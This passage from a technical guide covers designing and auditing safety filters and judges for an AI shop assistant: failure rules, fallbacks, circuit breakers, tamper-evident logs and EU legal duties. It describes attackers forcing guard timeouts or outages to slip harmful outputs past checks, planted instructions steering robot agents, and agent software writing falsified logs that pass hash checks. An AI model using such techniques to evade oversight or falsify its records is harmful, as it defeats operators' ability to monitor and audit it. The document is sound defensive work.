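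A judge can also be running but return no usable answer. If 10% of its answers were unreadable, as in the PolicyGuard test, 94 of the 940 large refunds it scores each day would go undecided, compared with about one because of downtime. The shop should therefore measure availability as the share of outputs that receive a valid decision in time, rather than as server uptime, which can be much higher.

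### Comparing the cost of sending and withholding

The choice depends on the probability *p* that an undecided output is harmful, the loss *L* if a harmful one goes through, and the cost *W* of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is cheaper on average when

$$pL > (1-p)W$$

Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 large refunds are fraudulent, a fraudulent refund loses £800, and withholding an honest one costs £3 in staff time and inconvenience. Sending an undecided refund has an expected cost of £16 (0.02 × £800), while withholding it has an expected cost of £2.94 (0.98 × £3), so the shop should withhold it.

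Suppose the other 80 harmful outputs are all replies, each causing a loss of £500, and that withholding a harmless reply costs 50p. With 980,000 replies a day, the expected loss from sending one unchecked averages about 4p, so sending it is cheaper than withholding it. But if 60 of the 80 harmful replies are among the 20,000 that the model writes using customer records, the expected loss for that group is £1.50 per reply, so the shop should withhold those replies and send the rest.

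The two costs are equal when

$$p = \frac{W}{W+L}$$

For replies, this is about 0.1%. If more than one undecided reply in 1,000 is harmful, the shop should stop sending them unchecked.

The shop can often delay an output instead of refusing it. Delaying a refund by an hour inconveniences the customer less than refusing it, which lowers *W* and strengthens the case for failing closed. The formula is unsuitable for harm that nobody can sensibly quantify. A system that might write instructions for a weapon should withhold any answer on that subject that the filter has not cleared or blocked, whatever the estimate.

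### Failures that are not random

The calculation so far assumes that the filter fails equally often on harmful and harmless outputs, but some judges fail more often on harmful ones. In Latif and colleagues' comparison of judges, one based on Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to grade text about chemical or biological weapons and other sensitive subjects. If a filter using such a judge failed open, it would let through some of the outputs that most needed checking.

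The company that provides the judge may also block the call. When Latif and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 a benchmark of 1,200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the provider blocked 96 and the model returned nothing for another 115. GPT-5.5 was answering the prompts, not judging them, but a judge's input can contain similar text. The study counted those empty results as safe, which is defensible for a model under test because it produced no harmful text. But an empty answer from a judge gives no information about the output it was supposed to check.

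Attackers can also cause failures on purpose. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text can make guards that reason before deciding run many times longer. If a guard reaches a hard time limit before deciding, the system must either block the output or let it through unchecked.

Let *f* be the share of harmful outputs on which the filter fails, and *m* the share it misses when it works. If the system fails open, the share that gets through is

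$$f+(1-f)m$$

With *m* at 10% and random failures at 0.1%, 10.09 of the shop's 100 harmful outputs get through each day. If attackers can make the filter fail on half of them, 55 get through. Those 50 extra failures in a million outputs lower availability only from 99.9% to 99.895%, but about 5% of the undecided outputs are now harmful, far above the 0.1% at which sending unchecked replies stops being worthwhile.

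An attacker who can't cause a failure may be able to wait for one. Repeated attempts help the attacker here, as they do against an inconsistent filter. If the filter fails randomly on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of meeting at least one failure. An outage may also be visible from outside, for example if the assistant suddenly answers faster or a provider announces a fault. The attacker could then time a single attempt to the outage, which a limit on attempts per customer wouldn't stop.

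To tell whether the filter is down or a particular reply is breaking it, the shop can send the filter a fixed, harmless test message. If the filter handles the test message but fails twice on the reply, the shop should withhold that reply, even if it is at the lowest risk level. If the test message fails too, the filter is probably down, and the usual failure rule applies. This test doesn't detect an attacker who overloads the whole filter, because the test message would also fail.

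### When withholding does harm

If every output needs the filter's approval, the whole assistant stops working when the filter fails, and anyone who can break the filter can stop the service. Staff under pressure to restore the service may then switch the filter off and forget to switch it back on.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) examines a similar problem in robots controlled by language models. An operator signs a structured description of the task, and a fixed program checks each proposed action against it. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the system rejects the action or asks for clarification. In a preliminary test, the models followed a planted instruction in 109 of 240 attacks, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. The paper also notes that rejecting every action would be secure but useless.

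In its main example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to a nurse station and has to arrive by 14:30. A printed notice says that the station is closed and that packages should go to a different one. The notice could be true or an attack. If the robot stops to ask, a false notice can't send the medicine to the wrong station, but the medicine may arrive late. Chepuri and Srivastava count false warnings that keep a robot waiting as attacks, because delay may be all the attacker wants.

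The same difficulty can arise in software. A health assistant that withholds "call an ambulance now" may do more harm than one that sends it unchecked. A bank's agent may need to freeze an account while a thief is emptying it. In the cost formula, *W* is large for these outputs.

One solution is a small set of emergency actions that people approve in advance and the system can take without the filter. Each should be a fixed message or function call, with no wording or arguments from the model. For example, the health assistant could always show the emergency number, and the bank could always freeze an account for ten minutes. Because these actions run unchecked, the set should stay small enough for people to test each one thoroughly.

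The trigger also needs protection, because if the model could declare an emergency itself, an attacker could plant text that leads it to do so. Chepuri and Srivastava put the emergency controller outside the language model, among the trusted parts of the system, and text that the robot's camera picks up can't change the robot's authorised task. The bank could base a freeze on its own record of recent payments instead of a message in the conversation.

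For most outputs, though, the objection is to refusing everything, which the shop can avoid by applying a different failure rule at each risk level and holding actions that can wait.

### Falling back to stricter rules

Fixed rules that run in the shop's own software can keep working when a rented judge is unavailable. They are much better than no check, but in Yang's test, the rules alone would have missed about ten times as many harmful actions as the rules and judge together.

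An attacker may cause a failure deliberately to face the weaker check. The fallback rules therefore have to be stricter, allowing only what the full filter would almost certainly have allowed. For example, the shop might normally let an existing customer change a delivery address if a guard model approves the change, but during an outage allow only addresses the customer has used before.

The shop could refine the failure defaults it set for each risk level into a fallback plan:

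| Output | Brief failure | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written without customer records | Apply fixed rules, send, and check later | The same |
| Reply written with customer records | Hold for two seconds and retry | Send a stock message with a phone number |
| Reversible action | Hold and retry | Allow only if the stricter rules permit it |
| Large refund | Hold and retry | Send to staff, and let any excess wait |

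Staff can handle a short outage. In four hours at average traffic, the assistant proposes about 167 large refunds, which take a little over eight hours of staff time to review. A full day's refunds would take half of the reviewers' hours and delay their usual work.

Checking replies later can't recall a message, but it lets the shop identify which customers received someone else's address. A 43-minute outage leaves about 30,000 outputs to check. A guard model that takes 30 milliseconds per output can check them all in 15 minutes on one machine.

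The fallback also has to be independent of whatever failed. If the rules and the judge read from the same account database, an outage disables both. The shop should list what each check depends on before counting one as a substitute for another.

### Retries and circuit breakers

Many failures are brief, so trying again often works. If attempts fail independently 0.1% of the time, a second attempt reduces the number of undecided outputs from 1,000 a day to one. During an outage, however, the second attempt usually fails for the same reason as the first.

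Retries can also make an overload worse. If 30 requests arrive each second at an overloaded filter and the software tries each one up to three times, the filter could receive up to 90 attempts a second. The shop should limit retries, wait a little longer before each one, and vary the waits at random so that the retries don't all arrive together.

The retries also have to fit within the time limit. If the shop allows 30 seconds for a large refund and 10 seconds per attempt, it can make two attempts with a few seconds between them. Three attempts would use the full 30 seconds, leaving no time for a pause between them.

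The system should retry only when a decision is missing, because retrying refusals would give a borderline refund several chances to pass. If the judge's answer is unreadable, repeating the call with the same settings may not help, because the judge may well return the same text. A different judge or a person is more useful in that case.

A circuit breaker stops the software from calling a filter that is clearly down. Without one, an agent that made 50 tool calls would wait more than eight minutes in total if each filter check timed out after 10 seconds. The shop could stop calling the filter after 20 failures in the last 100 checks and apply the failure rules immediately. It would then send a test message every ten seconds and resume normal checks after three correct responses in a row.

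An attacker can also exploit the breaker. If one customer's messages can trigger it, that customer can switch everyone's outputs to the fallback rules. The shop should therefore stop calling the filter only after failures from several customers and a failed test message.

### Failure halfway through a reply

Suppose a streaming filter stops responding after approving six of a reply's 16 pieces. The customer has already read those six. They passed the filter, so the software doesn't have to remove them for safety, but the incomplete reply may be misleading.

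The model is still working, so the software can let it finish while holding back the remaining ten pieces. If the filter recovers within two seconds, the customer notices only a pause. If it doesn't, the software can run the fixed rules on the whole text and show it, provided the reply didn't draw on customer records. Otherwise it should replace the fragment with a stock message.

If the shop uses immediate release, the customer may already have seen some unchecked text when the filter fails. The software should stop the stream, save exactly what the customer received, and check it after the filter recovers.

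The program also has to distinguish a finished check from a broken connection. If the connection closes without an error after the sixth piece, a carelessly written program may treat the lack of further warnings as approval. The filter should send an explicit final decision, along with how much text it covers, and the program should treat any text beyond that point as undecided.

### Restarting after an outage

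When the filter recovers, the shop shouldn't send all the held outputs to it at once, because the backlog could overload it again. Large refunds can go first and saved replies last. A held answer about a parcel may be out of date after four hours, so the assistant should write a new one.

The shop should check held refunds against the current account, since staff may already have paid some by hand during the outage. It should also give approvals an expiry time. Otherwise the payment service might act on an approval from before the outage, even though the account has since changed.

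Restoring a system from a backup can also make used approvals valid again. In AuthGuard-R, a registry records which signed tasks the robot has completed, so that nobody can reuse them. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that if the registry returns to an earlier state after a crash, a completed task with a genuine signature could become valid again. Likewise, if the shop restored yesterday's approval records, the payment service could accept an approval for a refund it had already paid. The service should keep its own permanent list of used approvals and check it before every payment.

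### Alerts and deliberate faults

People tend to complain when the filter fails closed but may not when it fails open, so the shop needs alerts for undecided outputs. At average traffic and 99.9% availability, about 0.7 outputs a minute are left undecided. Ten in one minute would almost never happen by chance and should trigger an alert to an engineer.

That limit wouldn't catch an attacker who spreads 50 failures over a day. A separate alert could flag customers with several undecided outputs, such as three in an hour, because random failures would rarely affect the same customer that often.

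A filter with an empty policy approves every output, so it leaves none undecided. The shop's filter normally raises about 1,090 flags a day, or 15 every 20 minutes. If it raises none for 20 minutes at average traffic, something is almost certainly wrong. At night the shop would need a longer interval. Sending a known harmful test output every minute would reveal the fault sooner.

The shop can test these arrangements by causing each failure deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. In a test copy of the system, it can replace the judge with a small program that never answers, returns half a sentence or uses an unknown label. It can also delete the policy file, overload the server, send text above the length limit, and cut the connection during a reply. The eight failures listed earlier and the four kinds of output in the fallback plan make 32 combinations, although some don't apply,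 such as a broken stream during a refund.

For each combination, the test should confirm that the software followed the failure rule, recorded the output as undecided and sent any alert that was due. Tests of an empty policy or a shortened input should also use a known harmful output, because either fault can produce a valid "allow". For a refund, the tester should check what the test payment service received, because the filter's log might show "undecided" even though the payment went through.

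The shop should repeat the tests after every change to the filter or the software around it, because a library update could change a default. It can also rehearse a failure on the live system at a quiet hour by blocking the connection to the judge for a few minutes. Engineers should be ready to restore the connection, and the exercise should use test refunds so that a mistake in the failure rule doesn't pay out real money.

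## Recording every decision so that it can be checked

Testing the failure rules and explaining a disputed refund both depend on the filter's log. The log needs enough detail to explain and repeat each decision, and nobody should be able to alter it unnoticed. It also has to be complete, which is harder to check because the check requires a second log that the filter doesn't write.

### The record of a refused refund

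Suppose the assistant proposes a £540 refund on a £700 order. The fixed rules find nothing wrong, but the judge gives a score of 0.94 because the customer has reported four missing parcels in a month. The filter refuses the refund, the customer complains, and a member of staff reviews the case the next day. The decision record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213,006 | Reveals gaps and lets later entries refer to this one |
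| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07.412 UTC | Matches the decision with other logs |
| Output digest | 9c41…e7 | Identifies the exact refund call |
| Context reference | Snapshot 7719, digest 52ab…0f | Points to the order, account and messages the filter read |
| Policy | Refund policy 14, digest d80e…31 | Identifies the exact text the judge received |
| Model | The judge's dated name, as the provider reported it | Identifies the model to rerun |
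| Software | Filter 3.8.1, rule set 22 | Identifies the code to rerun |
| Rules | Customer: pass. Card: pass. Total £540 of £700: pass | Shows which rule, if any, refused the call |
| Score | 0.94 | Shows how close the decision was |
| Thresholds | Allow below 0.2, refuse above 0.9 | Turns the score into a decision |
| Decision | Refuse | |
| Delay | 4.18 s | Checks the time budget |
| Error state | None, one attempt | Separates a refusal from a failure |
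| Reviewer's outcome | Refusal upheld, 6 October, record 49,102,771 | Measures the filter's errors |

A digest is a hash of the stored text. An auditor can hash the text again and compare the two hashes to confirm that the filter checked the same text. The record also needs a copy of the context, because the live account will probably have changed by the time anyone investigates.

If a rule had refused the call, the record would show the rule and the values it compared, such as "Total £720 of £700: fail". The judge wouldn't have run, so the score would be left blank, because a zero would look like a very safe score.

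The reviewer's outcome is a separate entry, written a day later, that refers back to the original. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that act under signed permissions. A person can approve an action after the system has refused it, but the approval becomes a new signed entry and the refusal stays in the log. Mandato also records the result of each condition in a permission separately. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan, but no measurements yet.

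An "allow" decision doesn't prove that a payment took place, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records what an agent proposed, what actually ran and what changed as a result, along with the policy check and any human approval. It leaves out the agent's reasoning because the reasoning varies between model versions and raises privacy concerns, and because the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The shop should at least keep its judge's final answer, since the shop's software extracted the decision from that text.

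Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the failures and the queries themselves, so the benefit in a real investigation could be smaller.

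### Records of allowed outputs

Recording only refusals and escalations would save most of the storage. The shop could then calculate the filter's precision, but not its missed-harm or false-alarm rates, because those also depend on the outputs the filter allowed.

If staff review a random 40 of the 800 large refunds that the judge allows each day, they can also estimate how much harm the filter misses. Suppose they find one fraud among the 400 refunds they review in ten days. That suggests 20 frauds among the 8,000 allowed, or two a day. If the filter stops 18 frauds a day, it misses about 10% of all frauds. But one case is weak evidence, and the true number could be from nearly zero to about 11 a day. If staff found ten frauds in 100 days, the range would narrow to between one and four a day.

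Records of allowed outputs also help the shop trace harm after learning about it. If a customer reports receiving someone else's address, the shop can look up the reply, see which version of the filter allowed it, and search for similar replies that the same version allowed. Without the record, the shop couldn't tell whether the filter had made a mistake or had never received the reply.

PunkGo, a recorder for agents on personal computers described in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), has the opposite gap because it writes nothing when it rejects an action for exceeding the agent's permissions. Zhang chose this deliberately and says operators could add such records. A filter needs these records because the shop couldn't otherwise investigate false alarms or notice a customer who keeps probing for a refund limit.

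### Repeating a logged decision

An engineer can check a record by rebuilding the decision in a test copy of the system that can't make payments. The check has four steps, and a mismatch means something different at each step.

| Step | Should it match? | Likely causes of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the stored output, context and policy | Always | Someone changed the text, or the software saved the wrong copy |
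| Rerun the fixed rules | Always | A rule read something that the record lacks, or the recorded version is wrong |
| Compare the logged score with the logged thresholds | Always | A fault in the code that turns scores into decisions |
| Rerun the judge ten times | Mostly | Ordinary noise if few runs differ, or a changed model or missing context if most do |

The first three steps don't need a model. In the example, 0.94 is above 0.9, so the decision should be "refuse". A record with that score and the decision "allow" would show a programming error, even if the judge no longer existed.

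The engineer should rerun the judge several times because its answers can vary. Suppose eight of ten reruns refuse the refund and two escalate it. If the judge refuses this refund 90% of the time, about a quarter of such tests would produce eight or fewer refusals, so the result is consistent with the record. If all ten reruns allow the refund, random variation is very unlikely to explain the difference. The engineer should then check whether the provider has changed the model and whether the saved context is complete.

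Software that doesn't change can reproduce its results exactly. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) specified every software component of a rule-based test, reran it in a fresh environment, and got the same output byte for byte. A rented model, however, may not be available to run again. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 rented models and saved the raw requests and responses so that others could audit the results even if the models changed. The shop should likewise save the raw request and response for each large-refund decision its judge makes.

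If an engineer can't repeat a decision, its record may still be accurate, but it no longer fully explains the decision. The shop could repeat 20 randomly chosen decisions each week to find missing fields before they are needed in a dispute.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by including the hash of each record in the calculation for the next:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

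Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two before hashing them. The hashes below are made up and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow a reply about a parcel | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Refuse a £540 refund | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Allow a £610 refund | 7be2 | 19d0 |

Suppose an intruder changes "refuse" to "allow" in record 2. An auditor who hashes the record again gets c35f instead of 7be2, and so knows the record has changed. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash with c35f, it no longer matches the previous hash stored in record 3. To hide the change, the intruder must therefore recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 19d0 to, say, 8e77.

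The software has to turn each record into the same bytes every time. If one program writes an amount as "540" and another as "540.0", the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a data format with fixed rules for numbers and the order of fields.

The chain is weak at its end, because if someone deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, including the last two. The chain revealed all of them except the edit and the deletion at the final event. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge in *PerceptFence* that their filter for assistants that watch a shared screen has a similar limit. Its check accepts a log that has lost its most recent entries, or even an empty log.

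A chain also can't reveal a complete rewrite. Anyone with full control of the database can change record 2 and recalculate everything after it, and the new chain will pass every internal check. They can also keep two valid versions and show a different one to each auditor.

### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

Anchoring is a way to detect deleted endings and rewritten logs by sending the latest hash and the number of records, at regular intervals, to a place that the log's operator can't alter. If an outside party holds "record 3, 19d0", nobody can delete record 3 or change the last hash to 8e77 without causing a mismatch.

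Anchoring protects only records made before the latest anchor. If the shop anchors its log every hour, someone who takes over the server at 2:59 can rewrite everything since 2:00. The shop also needs an alert for a missing anchor, because an operator who wanted to alter the log could delay the next anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues group records into batches and anchor one hash per batch. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They took the amount of computation from a test network and assumed the prices. At the lower price, the shop could anchor its million daily records in batches of 10,000 for about 23 cents a day, with about 14 minutes between anchors at average traffic.

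A blockchain is seldom necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. Two companies that trust the same timestamping service could use that service instead. A public blockchain is most useful when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance whom to trust. The study didn't test the alternatives against each other.

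If the shop arranges a batch's hashes in a tree, it can prove that it logged one decision without disclosing the others. The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. Zhang measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 records, and a log of a million would need about 20. The shop could give a customer the record of a refused refund along with this proof.

### Events that never entered the log

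Anchoring can't reveal a refund that the software never logged, because the existing records are genuine, their hashes match, and the outside copy agrees with them. Engineers say such a log has integrity (no undetected changes) but lacks completeness (the presence of every event).

Zhao uses two possible histories to prove that a log's integrity can't establish its completeness. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the second, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Every email had permission" is true only of the first history, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and anchors of the agent's own entries don't help, because they are also the same in both histories.

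Disproving the claim that every email was sent with permission takes less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated email with no matching entry in the permission log disproves the claim, as long as that log is complete. Supporting it requires evidence that would have revealed any email sent without permission, such as the log of a mail server that every email has to pass through.

Zhao therefore recommends settling four things before looking at any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop might claim that "we check every large refund". An auditable version would be "every refund above £500 that the payment service made for the assistant in October had already been approved, under refund policy 14, for the same order, amount and card". The auditor would need the filter's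 log, the staff approval log and the payment service's log.

In an invented case from the paper, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one. If that server's log is complete, the email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour has been lost, so the verdict is "undecidable", because a missing record doesn't prove that nobody gave permission. In another example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server's log lists four. Zhao did not test the method on real systems.

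### A test with false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study cited by Zhao, examined the software that runs coding agents and records what they do. The researchers gave one such program, aider, a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check. The researchers detected all 28 falsifications by comparing aider's logs with a log of the traffic between aider and the model, recorded outside aider.

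The hash chain was bound to pass because the program calculated the hashes after deciding what to write. Zhao's proof doesn't cover the 14 invented sentences, because it assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. An auditor has to compare the filter's log with outside records, looking both for events missing from the log and for log entries with no match in those records.

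Dai and colleagues also tested the comparison on altered records it had not been designed around. Agents produced 115 of these in five log formats, and the comparison found 109. It also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had defined in advance. Exceptions they added after reading the records cut that number to one, so the lower figure isn't a fair measure of false alarms. In a later test, they fixed all the rules before running three programs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

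Reading the log without an outside copy worked much less well. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones. Majority votes among groups of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on an experienced auditor to notice that something is missing.

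Logs can be incomplete even when nobody has attacked the system. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three, the program rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues had not altered the program, but in the later test they found tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs.

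An outside log can be wrong too. In another experiment, a program changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. A separate record of which programs ran and what codes they returned exposed all 11 such changes. All these tests used short coding tasks, so the detection rates may not apply to refunds.

### Matching approvals with payments

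The shop's best outside record of large refunds is the payment service's log, provided that a different team controls it. Comparing totals will catch a large gap, but two equal totals can hide several errors. Suppose the filter and the staff approve 900 large refunds in a day, and the payment service makes 900 payments. Matching them one by one might give this result:

| Result | Cases | Possible explanations |
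|---|---|---|
| Approval and payment agree on order, amount and card | 897 | |
| Same approval number, different amount | 1 | Software changed the call after the filter had checked it |
| Approval without a payment | 2 | The payment failed or is still waiting, or the approval is false |
| Payment without an approval | 2 | The refund bypassed the filter, a record is missing, or staff paid by hand |

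The match works only if both logs contain the details that determine an action's effect. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agents, current in September 2026, requires a log to include the requested action but does not require its arguments. A log containing only "refund" would not show the altered amount.

The payment service should also record which program or person asked for each payment. If staff and the assistant share an account, the shop can't tell whether an unmatched payment came from the assistant. The shop should allow for delays when matching payments to approvals, since the filter may approve a payment before midnight and the bank may make it after.

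The system that delivers replies could log a digest of each one, and the shop could compare that digest with the output digest in the filter's log. If the judge runs on a rented service, the provider may hold another copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log exactly. Comparing logs can't detect an action that none of them recorded, so it can't replace the payment service's own check for an approval.

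### Writing the record before releasing the output

Software can save the record before it releases an output, or release the output at once and save the record in the background. Saving in the background is faster, but a crash before the save finishes can leave a payment with no record. For large refunds, the shop should save the decision first, make the payment, and then add the payment's result as a second entry.

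With this order of steps, which LeanGuard also uses, the shop can recover from a crash at any point. If the software crashes before saving the decision, it hasn't paid anything. If it crashes after saving the decision but before recording the result, the shop finds an approval with an unknown outcome and checks with the payment service whether the payment went through.

Whether a log is complete can depend on when each record is written. Kodathala's gateway, which checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine, logs each decision before returning it to the agent. PunkGo receives the record of a command only after the agent has run it, so a crash in between could leave the command unrecorded.

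Published delays for writing a record are small, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| System | Median delay | Slower cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms | 30 ms at p99 |
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | 0.9 to 1.8 ms at the 95th percentile |
| aiAuthZ | At most 0.03 ms per model tested | Not reported |

Zhang's figures are the safest guide for the shop because they clearly include the time to save the record to storage. Kodathala's paper describes its figure in one place as the time for a policy check and in another as including two encrypted database writes, so the figure may leave out some of the waiting time. Agent Flight Recorder takes 30 milliseconds to prepare and sign an anchor after every hundredth event. This delay would use almost a third of the shop's time budget for a reply, so the shop should prepare anchors in the background.

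PunkGo recorded about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer. The shop averages 12 outputs a second, or 29 at two and a half times its normal traffic, so it could save every record before releasing the output. Saving a record would take 1.3 milliseconds, little more than 1% of the 100-millisecond budget. Waiting for a second machine to confirm that it has saved its own copy would take longer, so the shop may want to do that only for large refunds.

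### When the log is unavailable

If the filter approves a large refund but can't save the record, the software should treat the refund as undecided and hold it. Otherwise, anyone who could disable the log could also make payments that nobody can trace. A refusal can take effect immediately, because it causes no payment, but the software should keep trying to record it.

For replies, the shop can save the records on the filter's own disk and copy them to the main log later. At 5 kilobytes each, the 30,000 records from a 43-minute outage would take 150 megabytes. If the local disk fails as well, the shop could still answer questions about shoe sizes but should hold replies based on customer records, because it could not later find out who received what.

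If the anchoring service fails, the problem is less serious because the records still exist. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions continue without an anchor until the service returns. The shop could accept this for an hour or so, with an alert, because it could still detect most changes to the records of large refunds from the payment service's log.

The shop can test these arrangements by stopping the software just before and just after it saves a record, then comparing its log with the test payment service's log. Racioppi plans a similar test for Mandato, aims to record every call, and would treat any gap as a defect.

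### Storage and sensitive text

At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a million records a day without the full text take up about half a gigabyte, or 94 gigabytes over six months. If the shop also keeps an average of 4 kilobytes of text for each output, the six-month total rises to about 830 gigabytes. It can reduce the total by saving each version of the policy once and referring to it by its digest.

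Privacy is a bigger problem than disk space. A filter that stops the assistant from revealing a customer's address may copy the address into its log, which then accumulates the most sensitive text the assistant has generated. Negi and Beshane therefore record the filter's actions without the sensitive text, but nobody can then rerun the judge on that text. The shop could keep the text encrypted and separate from the log, with access limited to the staff who investigate disputes.

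Someone can also work out the original text from its digest if the text is easy to guess. If a log contains the hash of a card number along with its first six and last four digits, only a million combinations remain for the other six digits, and a computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the number before hashing it and storing that value with the encrypted text.

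An auditor investigating three decisions shouldn't be able to read the rest. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so the operator can give the auditor only the three keys needed. However, the software derives all the keys in a batch from a single key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch.

### Erasing text without breaking the chain

Deleting an old record would break the hash chain, but keeping every customer's messages forever may be unlawful. Kodathala avoids this conflict by calculating each record's hash from the decision and a digest of the content, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the record, and records the erasure in the log.

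In the three-record example, the shop could erase the customer's messages from record 2 and keep the refusal, the versions and the digests. The hash would still be 7be2, so the chain would still verify. The shop could no longer rerun the judge, but it could still check whether any copy the customer had kept matched the digest.

The erasure has to include backups and any keys that can recover the text. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. Even after erasure, the remaining data may identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether such erasure satisfies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy, and how easily someone could link that data to a person.

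### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deal with logs for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and certain systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can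 change the six-month minimum.

In February 2026, Zhang wrote that the high-risk duties would take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them. According to Zhao, the logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

An assistant that answers questions about parcels and proposes refunds would not normally be high-risk, so these articles would not require the shop to log its filter's decisions. If the shop added a feature that decided which customers could buy on credit, it would have to check again whether the system was high-risk. A filter attached to a high-risk system would probably produce events that the system needs to log, such as a refusal to release an assessment.

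Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or blockchains, even for high-risk systems. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. None of the three articles requires a filter to give the same decision twice for the same input, or to save a record before releasing each output. More detailed technical standards on logging were still unfinished in September 2026.

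The GDPR can apply to the shop's log even when the AI Act's logging duties don't. It requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need and to be able to show that they comply. The shop therefore can't use the AI Act's six-month minimum to justify keeping every conversation for that long. It might delete the text of ordinary replies after 30 days and keep the text of large-refund decisions until the customer and the bank can no longer dispute the payment.
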